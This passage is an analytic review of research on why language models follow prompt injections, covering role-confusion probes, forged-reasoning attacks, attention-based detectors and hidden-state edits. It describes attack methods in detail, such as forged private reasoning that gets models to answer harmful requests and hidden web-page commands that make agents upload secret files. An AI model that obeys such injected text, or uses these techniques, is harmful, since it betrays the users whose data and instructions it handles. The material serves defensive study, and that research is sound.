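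### Four models and 200 conversations

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took user messages from 200 conversations in two public datasets and had each model write its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. They then compared correctly tagged conversations with versions wrapped entirely in tool tags, as a webpage or an inbox would be.

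| Model | User-style text in user tags: user score | Same text in tool tags: user score | Same text in tool tags: tool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score stayed between 76% and 88% inside tool tags. It would have dropped to nearly zero if the tags determined the scores. Assistant-style text inside tool tags kept an assistant score of 85% to 98%. The pattern held across the layers, so the tags did not determine the scores later in the computation either.

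The tag had some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user score was about 20 times the average tool score when the text was inside user tags, and about 4 times when it was inside tool tags. Changing the tag therefore cut the ratio by a factor of about five, but the text still scored mainly as user text. Ye and colleagues describe the tags as "weak offsets" to the effect of style, which fits these numbers better than their statement that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model.

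Whole conversations are also an extreme case, because every sentence in them sounds like part of a chat. A real injection is usually a line or two inside other text. When Ye and colleagues hid a command and some forged reasoning in webpages, the command's tokens scored an average of 51% as user text and 33% as tool output across 100 attempts. The stranger's request for the spreadsheet, at the end of an otherwise ordinary email, might get similarly mixed scores.

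### Position and system text

Position was the strongest cue Ye and colleagues found for system text. They removed all tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5%. Even when it was at the start, its score dropped quickly from token to token.

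The model probably learned to associate position with role during its own training, where system text comes first and position therefore predicts the role about as well as the tag does. The probe's training cannot explain the association, because every tag had appeared at the same positions. Ye and colleagues suggest that this association causes long system prompts to lose priority, because the model no longer represents text further down as system text.

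The position test covered only gpt-oss-20b and used an unusual input. A system prompt that follows 100 tokens of untagged chat may rarely occur in a model's training data. Some chat formats forbid late system prompts, including Qwen 3.5's, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) note in *Position, Role or Label?*. The test shows that gpt-oss-20b has not learned to recognise a system tag wherever it appears, but training that always puts the tag in one place would do little to teach a model to do so.

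### In what sense the representation is unconstrained

Under the representational explanation, the model's internal record of who is speaking is unconstrained, meaning that the tag is one cue among several and has no guaranteed weight. A model that relies on style makes few mistakes about the speaker in ordinary conversations, because the cues there agree.

An attacker can't change the tag, but he can change the other cues. The stranger in the running example chooses his wording and format, and can write "the following is from the user" above his request. He has less control over position, because the system prompt and the user's request come before his email.

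*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes claimed provenance, which is what a text says about its origin, from role-based provenance, which is its place in the conversation format, and authenticated provenance, which someone has established outside the text. If a model gives more weight to text that seems to come from a certain source, and identifies that source by features an outsider can write, the outsider can copy those features and get the same weight. To prevent this, the model would have to identify the source by something outsiders cannot reproduce, such as a tag they cannot forge.

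Behavioural experiments also suggest that models combine several cues. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied their position, role tag and text label in 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. The role tag also mattered, but not in the way developers intend. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or decide where to write a file, every model tested followed an operator's policy less often when it opened the system message than when the same labelled text opened a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing only the role tag around a passage affects whether models explicitly flag an error in it. Both results require role tags to have some effect inside the model.

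### What a probe that follows style leaves open

A role probe measures the hidden state along one direction for each role. Ye and colleagues show that both style and tags move the hidden state along these directions, but their experiments do not rule out that some other direction encodes the true tag.

In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers, $(x, y)$. On neutral text, a user tag produces states around $(1, 1)$ and a tool tag produces states around $(-1, -1)$. Both numbers are equally informative, so a probe that distinguishes user text from tool text gives them equal weight. It adds them and labels the text "user" if the sum is positive.

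Suppose user-like wording adds 4 to $x$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. A user-like sentence inside a tool tag then has the state $(3, -1)$. The sum is 2, so the probe classifies the sentence as "user", even though $y$ still identifies the tag correctly. Holding style constant kept the training data clean, but it also prevented the probe from learning to ignore style and rely on $y$ alone.

In a different model, user-like wording might add 4 to both numbers and tool-like wording might subtract 4 from both. The user-like sentence in a tool tag is then at $(3, 3)$, and a tool-like sentence in a user tag is at $(-3, -3)$. Every state lies on one line, and style moves it further along that line than the tag does, so no weighted sum of the two numbers can recover the tag for all texts. Ye and colleagues claim something close to this when they write that tags and style map to the same internal feature.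 A footnote qualifies the claim to "overlapping linear projections", which would be true of both imaginary models. Their probe would also classify the user-like sentence in a tool tag as "user" in both models.

If the tag still has a direction separate from style, developers could repair the problem by training the model to rely on that direction to determine whose instructions to follow. If style and tag share a single direction, developers would first have to change how the model represents the tag.

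### A test that would separate the two possibilities

An experimenter could take texts in several styles, such as user requests, model reasoning, web pages and program output, and put each text inside each tag in turn. She would then train a new probe to predict the tag from the model's hidden states. Because style doesn't predict the tag in this data, the probe could only learn to predict it from other information in those states. She would test the probe on new texts, including some in a style left out of the training.

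If the new probe identified the tool tag around user-like text, the hidden states would still contain information about the tag in a form that is easy to read. If the probe failed at every layer, that would support the stronger claim, at least for linear methods. She should also include the hidden states of the tags, because later tokens can draw on those directly through attention. She would then have to edit the hidden states along the new direction and see whether the model's behaviour changed, since a model's hidden states may contain information that it never uses.

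No published study seems to have done exactly this, but two from October 2026 come close. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into an assistant, user or system message, so that only the role differed. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the hidden states clearly distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of these models could also report the difference. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the text was in an assistant message, and at most 0.07 if it was in a user or system message.

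Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states of six models that could recognise their own messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant values with the user ones. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every model, while making the same replacement along eight random directions changed it by at most 0.15. The models still answered unrelated questions correctly. The models had therefore been using the information that the edit removed.

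The six models included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Ye and colleagues had found that in these two models, assistant-style text keeps a high assistant score inside tool tags. In the same two models and Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the tokens that close a message. Ye and colleagues exclude those tokens from their probes, so the models may keep a usable record of the role there that the probes miss.

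This is good evidence against the claim that role boundaries vanish inside the model, but it doesn't show whether the same holds under prompt injection. Li and colleagues didn't test text written to imitate one role inside another role's tags. They also compared assistant, user and system messages, whereas the email assistant has to distinguish the user's messages from tool output. Of the 25 models, 12 did not distinguish their own messages from the others at all.

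In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) put two cues in conflict, the wording before a command and the quotation marks around it. In each prompt, a command such as a sum to calculate follows either "Execute this request", which makes it an instruction, or "Summarize this note", which makes it data. The command appears with or without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they trained probes to tell instructions from data, then reversed the link between quotation marks and role. They measured success as AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, where guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

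So these models represent whether a command is meant to be carried out, independently of its punctuation. But every prompt was a user message, so the role tag never changed, and the difference in role came from the words of the request. Yu and colleagues also read the hidden state at the last token before the model acts, where the state may reflect only the task the model is about to do.

Another of their experiments strengthens that suspicion. They took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and one for a calculation, and transferred only the value along the "role" direction from one to the other. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this reversed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Both prompts contain a genuine request from the user, so if the direction represented only role, its value should have been nearly the same in both and the transfer should have changed little.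 The direction appears to carry information about the chosen action as well.

Two more experiments provide evidence that models can keep related kinds of information separate. When Yu and colleagues removed the directions that identified the channel a text had come through, such as a tool or the assistant's stored memory, they could still read role almost as well (AUROC 0.958, down from 0.972). Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that conflicts between system and user instructions form a different internal pattern from conflicts over social cues such as authority. Style and tag could also be separable, but neither experiment tested that pair.

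### Model size and linear methods

Ye and colleagues probed four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes need access to hidden states, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) trained role probes on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. This extends the method to another model family but not to larger models. Gupta and Tembey used the system score to distinguish prompts containing an injection from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma. They call this use of the probes exploratory.

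The method also works only for roles that a model separates linearly. Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but fewer did so for reasoning. The tomato conversation comes from gpt-oss-20b, which they found unusually good at separating all the roles and which therefore suits the method especially well. Because they discard probes that fail on real conversations, their results describe only the roles and models for which a linear probe works.

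A nonlinear classifier might find the tag where a linear one fails. If outsiders cannot forge the tag, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that some difference in the hidden states almost surely remains. But a difference that only a complex classifier can detect may be of little use to the model. Attention applies learned linear transformations to hidden states before comparing them. It can therefore most easily use information that a linear probe could also find.

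## Whether a misread role decides if the attack succeeds

A probe can show that a model represents a stranger's request much as it represents user text, but that doesn't explain why the model sends the spreadsheet. The model may mistake the request for the user's. Or it may recognize that the request came from an outside email and carry it out anyway, either because training never taught it to refuse such requests or because it judges this one legitimate. Ye and colleagues describe the first possibility as a failure of perception and the second as a failure of obedience, and they argue for the first.

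### What behavioural studies can show

Many studies of this question look only at what models write. For example, *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) used prompts with two conflicting instructions, one in the system message and one in the user's message. A model should follow the one in the system message. Ye and colleagues cite this paper among several studies in which models often behaved the same way after experimenters swapped instructions between roles.

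Suppose the system message and another message ask for a summary in different languages, one in English and one in French, and the model writes in French regardless of which message asks for it. A model that can't tell the two messages apart would do this, but so would one that distinguishes them perfectly and hasn't learned that the system message takes priority. Outputs alone therefore can't show which kind of model a study has tested.

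Ye and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b's hidden states in 160 of these conflicts, before the model answered, and computed the ratio of its system score to its user score. They used this ratio to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.60 for the average size of the hidden states. The representation of role therefore carries some information about which instruction the model will follow. But given one conflict where the model follows the user and one where it doesn't, the predictor still ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

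### Forged reasoning

To test perception more directly, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that adds text to a user's message or a web page. The text imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the model is allowed to do what the attacker wants. The researchers expected a model to scrutinise an argument from outside but to act on a conclusion that seemed to be its own.

They first tried the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Without the forgery, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%. The attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Minimax-M2, which are from other developers.

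A second experiment was closer to the email assistant. An agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets, and the user's prompt warned the agent about malicious commands. With the command alone, gpt-oss-20b tried to upload the file in 26% of cases and the other five models in at most 2%. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, all six models tried to upload it in between 56% and 70% of cases.

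To test whether the forged reasoning simply persuaded the models, Ye and colleagues replaced its plausible justifications in the chat setting with absurd ones that made permission depend on something irrelevant, such as the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. A model that weighed the argument as an outsider's claim should have rejected the absurd versions noticeably more often.

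This counts against the idea that these attacks succeeded because they told a convincing lie. It doesn't show that the models mistook the text for their own reasoning, since they might follow any passage that looks like a finished deliberation about safety rules, whoever wrote it.

### Removing the style

Ye and colleagues next had another language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, with instructions to keep the content the same. The attacks' average success rate across the six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in each model.

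In gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the original forgeries an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. After the rewrite, their reasoning score fell to 29% and their user score was 63%. The probe classified most of the rewritten text correctly, as coming from the user. The original forgeries' reasoning scores started low and rose through the passage, as if each sentence in the right style added evidence that the text was reasoning.

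In a more detailed test on gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues changed one feature of the style at a time.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into normal sentences | 42% | 26% |
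| Rewrite the whole style | 20% | 10% |

(Some of these numbers differ from others in the paper, which elsewhere gives success above 80% for the unaltered attack on this model and a reasoning score of 29% after the full rewrite. The differences between rows are more informative than the levels.)

Replacing a single phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, though the change can hardly have made the argument less convincing. So wording matters far more than the quality of the argument, as the representational explanation predicts.

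It is harder to establish whether wording works by changing the perceived role. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about safety policies before they answer. This training could have taught the models to associate permission written in this clipped style directly with compliance, without first representing who is speaking. Style is also hard to separate from meaning here. Someone who writes "the user wants" implies that they are not the user, so replacing the phrase also removes an implicit claim about the source.

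### Probe scores and success

If misreading causes the attack to succeed, attempts with higher reasoning scores from the probe should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues pooled 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, using both the original and rewritten forgeries, and grouped them by that score. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest.

But half of these passages were original forgeries in the reasoning style, and half were rewritten without it. The originals score higher and succeed more often, so the combined data would show a rising trend even if the score did not predict success within either group. The curve may therefore mostly repeat the result of the style test.

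Ye and colleagues' test on agents avoids some of this problem because it uses the same upload command in all 212 templates. Some templates identified the command's author in plain words, some used another model's chat format, some used such a format with altered spacing or capital letters, and 30 gave no sign of any role. The researchers hid each templated command in one of ten Wikipedia pages and ran gpt-oss-20b 1,000 times, measuring the user score on the words of the command alone. The attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score.

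A template that names the user might be a better attack for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a regression that takes the stated role into account. If $p$ is the probability of success and $U$ is the user score between 0 and 1, their result is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

where $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template attributes the command to the user, $D_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if it attributes the command to a tool, and both are 0 if it attributes the command to the assistant. For a template of this last kind, an increase in $U$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from 28% to 70%. The user score therefore adds information beyond what the template claims.

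This is the paper's best evidence that role confusion matters for ordinary injections, but it is still a correlation. Templates differ in how clearly they set the command apart from the rest of the page, and a command that stands out may be both easier to follow and more like a user's message. The user direction may also capture both that the user wrote a text and that the text calls for action, since the two usually go together in training. The score would then predict obedience partly because it measures the model's readiness to obey.

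A high user score also doesn't seem to be enough for an attack to succeed. In gpt-oss-120b, user-style text still scored mainly as user text inside tool tags, but the model attempted the upload in at most 2% of cases when the page contained only the command. The two experiments used different texts, so the command may have scored lower. Ye and colleagues would probably say that the model recognised a familiar kind of attack from training. If so, the attack usually failed because of that recognition, even though the model was prone to misread the role.

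### Editing the hidden state

Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed the effect on the hidden states. A stronger test is to change the hidden states directly while keeping the text the same. If the attack then fails, the difference can't be due to wording.

Yu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Qwen-2.5-7B. They used the direction $d$ that separates instructions from data in their controlled prompts, and edited the hidden state $h$ as follows:

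$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda \max(0,\ h^{\top}d - \mu)\, d$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value along that direction for harmless prompts. If a hidden state's value exceeds $\mu$, the edit reduces that value by $\lambda$ times the excess. At layer 24, with $\lambda = 32$, the edit reduced attack success from 46% to 26% and left accuracy on harmless tasks unchanged. In another test, with six tools, it reduced the use of malicious arguments in tool calls from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on harmless arguments went from 92.5% to 91.2%. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Yu and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from sampling error.

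The size of the edit makes the result harder to interpret. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would return the hidden state exactly to the harmless average, but $\lambda = 32$ leaves it 31 times as far below the average as it started above it, which may be unlike any state the model normally produces. The transfer experiment also suggested that this direction carries information about which tool the model is about to choose, so the edit may disrupt that choice as well as the model's reading of the source.

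The model's hidden states already distinguish instructions from data in layers where changing the role component has almost no effect on the choice of tool. Transferring that component at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, but transferring it at layers 18 to 22 usually did. A probe that successfully reads role in an early layer may therefore be reading information that is not yet in the form the model uses to choose a tool.

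Yu and colleagues also tested attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents with tools. In cases where the model had resisted an injection, they replaced its hidden state just before the next action with the state from a matching case where the injection had succeeded. At layer 20, this raised attack success to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for control edits. The reverse replacement lowered success in the hijacked cases to 15.2%. The outcome can therefore still change at that point, but the replacement transfers everything that differs between the two cases, including the planned action, so the result doesn't show that misread roles caused the attacks to succeed.

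Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found that the effect of role on an attack's success depends on the model. Editing hidden states along an axis between user text and tool text changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but not on Qwen3-30B. Ye and colleagues had found role confusion in both models, but they related probe scores to behaviour only in gpt-oss-20b, so their tests could not reveal this difference. Qwen3-30B may represent injected text as user text without that representation determining whether it obeys.

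The negative result on Qwen3-30B is also uncertain because an edit can fail if the axis misses the part of the representation that the model relies on. Russinovich found another direction by comparing episodes in which a model followed an embedded instruction with matched episodes in which it resisted. Adding this direction to the hidden states of the injected text made attacks more successful in four models, including Qwen3-30B. In Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. Adding random directions never increased success. Subtracting his direction reduced success in all five models he tested.

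So the way a model represents the injected text affects whether it complies. But Russinovich derived this direction from attack outcomes and describes it as a signal to treat the text as an instruction. A model could represent text as an instruction without representing the user as its author.

His experiments also include attacks that a misread role explains poorly. In these, the assistant makes the tool call the user wanted, but with a value supplied by the attacker, such as a false address for a message the user asked it to send. Russinovich could not predict whether these attacks would succeed from the hidden states of the retrieved text. His probes could predict this only once the model was writing the value. An email that supplies a false address doesn't have to sound like the user, because the assistant was supposed to take information from it.

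### Signs of an injection in models that comply

A model that follows an injection even though its internal states reveal that the injection is present might seem to have recognised the attack and obeyed anyway. The clearest example is in *BASIS*, where Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a prompt contains an injection and another to predict whether the injection will succeed.

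Both probes use attention instead of hidden states. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which perform separate attention calculations in parallel. For each head, Qin and colleagues measured the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the developer's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and to the untrusted data, $S_{\text{data}}$. The probes receive the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

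from every head. A low value means that the head draws mostly on the data.

The first probe had an average AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. In one set of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B during a sentiment classification task, it detected every attack, including the 265 that the model followed. The second probe was less accurate, missing 19 of the 265 successful attacks and wrongly predicting success for 21 of the 235 that the model resisted. For the same model, the first probe typically relied on about ten heads and the second on 100 to 300, and the weights of the two probes were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had little in common. Qin and colleagues conclude that sensing an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal processes.

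The results show that an injection leaves a clear trace whether or not it succeeds, but not that the model represents where the injection came from. To compute the ratio, Qin and colleagues labeled each token as instruction or data, which gave the probe the correct boundary. A command in the data might attract attention because the model treats it as the user's. The detector would still work, since it relies on the researchers' labels, not the model's representation, to identify the command as data.

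The near-orthogonal weights are also weaker evidence than they appear. The method is designed to select few heads, and when several carry similar information, it may pick only some of them. Two probes can therefore rely on different heads even if the signals they detect overlap.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) claim more directly that models already separate instructions from data internally. They compared hidden states in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that instructions and factual text were much easier to separate in the tuned version. They suggest that instruction tuning compresses the representation of instructions into a small region, while factual text remains spread out. Their detector, AEGIS, looks for a direction that separates the average instruction from the average factual text while giving little weight to differences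 among instructions.

AEGIS detects the form of an instruction, so it should respond to "send me the salary spreadsheet" whether the user or the stranger wrote it. The software already tracks which part of the prompt is external, and it raises an alarm if the detector finds an instruction there. A model could identify the stranger's request as an instruction and still attribute it to the user. In fact, a model that confuses roles in the way Ye and colleagues describe would have to identify the text as an instruction before it could mistake it for one of the user's.

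In the post *Modeling LLMs via Structured Self-Modeling (SSM)*, Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, asked a model whether a request was safe and whether it would comply, then sent the request itself in a separate call. The model called requests for malicious content unsafe whether they were in ordinary language or a structured data format. But it predicted that it would refuse the ordinary-language requests and comply with the structured ones, and it did so. The predictions were correct about 90% of the time for GPT-4o, 70% for Claude 3 Haiku and 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

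These are older models, and an accuracy of 60% is not far above what guessing would achieve if refusal and compliance were equally common. A more serious limitation is that the requests came directly from the user, so there was no source to misread. The experiment shows that a model can identify a request as dangerous when asked and still carry it out, but the two steps took place in separate calls, so the judgement may not have been available to the model while it was complying.

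A model can also recognise that a command is dangerous and still misread its source. In one of the agent attacks by Ye and colleagues, the model noted in its own reasoning that it was not allowed to upload secrets, but then accepted the forged reasoning and uploaded them. On their account, it treated the forgery as its own later decision that an exception applied. Evidence against the misreading hypothesis would have to show that the model correctly attributes the injected text to an outsider at the moment it obeys, which none of these three detection and prediction studies measures.

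### Objections and newer models

Schneier (2026) recommended the work to readers of his blog in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, where a commenter, Clive Robinson, objected to its proposed remedy. He argued that models will never perceive roles infallibly, just as people never have, and that prompt injection resembles the social engineering criminals use to deceive employees. He offered no experiment, and his argument does not weaken the evidence about the cause. Better perception of roles could prevent many attacks without being infallible. The differences Russinovich found between models are a more serious problem for the account, since they suggest that role confusion can be present without controlling behaviour.

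The role-confusion researchers have since acknowledged that most leading closed models now resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't resemble their own, but still misread roles. This is a guess, since outsiders can't inspect those models' hidden states. If it is right, a misread role no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds, because a model can represent a passage as reasoning and then discount it.

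Ye and colleagues consider this a poor defence. A model that can't reliably tell forged reasoning from real reasoning must also give less weight to its own conclusions. Its written reasoning would then be a worse predictor of its actions.

On a more favourable interpretation, a model that notices that a passage doesn't sound like its own thinking has learned something true about where the passage came from, although it still relies on style to do so. To test whether a model relies on style alone or tracks the tool tag, an experimenter could copy its real reasoning from an earlier conversation into a web page. A model that relies on style alone should accept the passage as its own thinking because the style is authentic, while one that tracks the tag should treat it as part of the page.

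## How injected text competes for attention

An injected instruction can change what the model does only if information from it reaches later tokens, which happens through attention. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of prompt injection in the attention weights. They argue that an injected instruction succeeds by drawing weight away from the instruction the model should follow.

### How one line takes weight from another

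Consider a single attention head at the position where the assistant is about to choose its next action. It converts the score $s_j$ of each earlier token $j$ into a weight:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights always add up to 1, so text can gain weight only if other text loses it. To keep the numbers small, the example treats each passage as one token. The user's request has a score of 2 and the ordinary inbox text has a score of 1. The table shows what happens when someone adds a line to one of the emails.

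| Added line | Its score | Weight on user's request | Weight on rest of inbox | Weight on added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| A harmless sentence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The stranger's request | 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| The same request, reworded to score higher | 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The user's request keeps the same score, but its attention weight falls from 0.73 to 0.24. Adding a harmless sentence also lowers this weight, so a drop isn't enough to identify an attack. In real models, many heads put spare weight on the first token of the prompt, and an injected line may take its share from there rather than from the user's request.

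An attention weight also doesn't determine what information a head passes on. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers inserted a false concept directly into a model's hidden states, which is a different intervention from prompt injection. Certain heads still attended to the correct name at least as strongly as before, but they passed on the false name.

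### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B an instruction followed by data to process, with or without an injected command in the data. For each attention head, they summed the weights that the last token of the prompt gave to the original instruction. In some heads, this sum was high for ordinary data and much lower when the data contained an injection, because attention had moved to the injected command. They called this the distraction effect. The types of attack that succeeded more often also left less total attention on the original instruction.

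Only some attention heads show the effect. To find them, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences and added a basic injection to the end of a copy of each. They kept a head if its average attention to the instruction on the normal sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on the attacked sentences plus four standard deviations. A detector that averages attention over these heads worked on two public datasets and on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so the heads respond to many injections besides the one used to find them.

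However, attention can be a good way to detect attacks without being the reason they succeed. The attacked sentences are longer than the normal ones, and in the example above even a harmless addition reduced the weight on the request. The influence could also run the other way. If earlier layers have already steered the model towards the injected task, later heads will attend to the injected command because the answer depends on its details.

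The method also selects heads by whether an injection is present, not by whether it succeeds. Attention evidently shifts somewhat in failed attacks too, since Qin and colleagues' attention-based detector also caught the attacks the model resisted.

Later work has found the same shift in other settings. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports it in a model trained to resist injection, after attackers had optimised their text against successive stages of that training. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) studied models that grade students' answers, and found that an injected plea for marks drew attention away from the grading rubric. A warning in the prompt restored some of the attention to the rubric. But of the three warnings compared, those that received more attention did not always suppress the attack better, so competition for attention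 can't fully explain which instruction the model follows.

### Blocking and steering attention

To test whether attention causes an injection to succeed, an experimenter has to change the attention weights and leave the text alone. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 90 AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model. The attack had succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. In layers 31 to 47, the injected text drew more attention in the successful attacks than in the failed ones, and a few attention heads accounted for most of the difference.

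The researchers then blocked attention from the last token to the injected text in selected layers while the model wrote its response. They counted an attack as reversed if the model no longer made the malicious tool call.

| Layers | Number of layers blocked | Attacks reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 47 | 5 | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| 3 to 27 | 7 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| 51 to 63 | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attention in the middle layers determines the outcome. With so few cases, the difference between 9 and 4 might be chance. All three rows use the same 28 attacks, so the appropriate check is McNemar's test, which counts only the attacks that one block reversed and the other didn't. The paper gives totals but doesn't list which attacks both blocks reversed. Even so, the totals limit the possible test results.

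Suppose the middle block also reversed all four of the attacks that the early block reversed. Five attacks then responded only to the middle block and none only to the early one. If the two blocks were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

If the two blocks reversed entirely different attacks, the split is 9 to 4 and $p$ is about 0.27. Every other overlap gives a value in between. Even the lowest $p$ is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance could explain the difference. For the comparison with the late layers, $p$ is between 0.03 and 0.15. The researchers had also picked the five middle layers because attention differed most there between successes and failures, which favours those layers in the test.

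Another experiment provides better evidence that attention matters. Chen and colleagues added a constant $b$ to the score of every injected token in the same five layers. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^b$ before the head rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

| Constant added to the score | Factor | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10 of 28 successful attacks stopped |
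| −5 | 0.007 | 6 of 28 stopped |
| −2 | 0.14 | 2 of 28 stopped |
| −1 | 0.37 | 1 of 28 stopped |
| +1 | 2.7 | 5 of 32 failed attacks succeeded |
| +2 | 7.4 | 7 of 32 succeeded |
| +5 | 148 | 8 of 32 succeeded |
| +10 | 22,026 | 15 of 32 succeeded |

Larger changes in either direction have larger effects. The difference between 1 and 10 stopped attacks is unlikely to be due to chance, since $p$ is at most about 0.01 whatever the overlap. Attention to the injected text in these layers therefore influences what the model does. The researchers steered no other layers, so the experiment doesn't show that these five differ from the rest.

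Attention in these layers doesn't fully determine the outcome either. Adding 10 to the scores should make the heads draw almost entirely on the injected text, unless its original share was tiny, yet 17 of the 32 attacks that had failed still failed. Almost two-thirds of the successful attacks still succeeded when attention to the injected text was almost completely blocked. The model may still have had access to the injected text in other layers, or tokens after the injection may have already picked up information from it and passed it on.

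Chen and colleagues describe the mechanism as a threshold that the injected text crosses when it gets enough attention. In support, they note that the model's next-token predictions were confident when attacks clearly succeeded or failed, and uncertain when they partly succeeded. The counts in the table rise gradually, but this could be because each attack has its own sharp threshold at a different level.

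### Nearly identical hidden states

A result in the same study seems to contradict the representational explanation. Chen and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, separately for successful and failed attacks. The two averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. They also replaced the last token's hidden states in the middle layers with those from an earlier version of the same attack. This reversed the outcome in 1 of 28 cases, and the opposite replacement reversed it in 2 of 28. They conclude that attention drives the model's compliance, rather than differences in representation.

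But two vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in a way that decides the outcome. If both have length $r$, the distance between them is

$$r\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

Two vectors of length $r$ with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 0.32$r$ apart. Suppose successful attacks produce the state $(10, 1)$ and failed ones produce $(10, -1)$. The large first number represents what the cases share, such as the chat format, the tools and the presence of an injection. The two states have a similarity of 0.98, but the sign of the second number is always enough to tell them apart.

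Experiments on other models confirm that a small part of the hidden state can control behaviour. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and had users tell it to abandon that role. When the model complied, the researchers replaced its hidden state at the end of the prompt with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. At layer 24 of 36, this turned 90.5% of the compliant answers into refusals. Changing the 2,560-dimensional state along only eight directions still produced refusals in 81.0% of cases.

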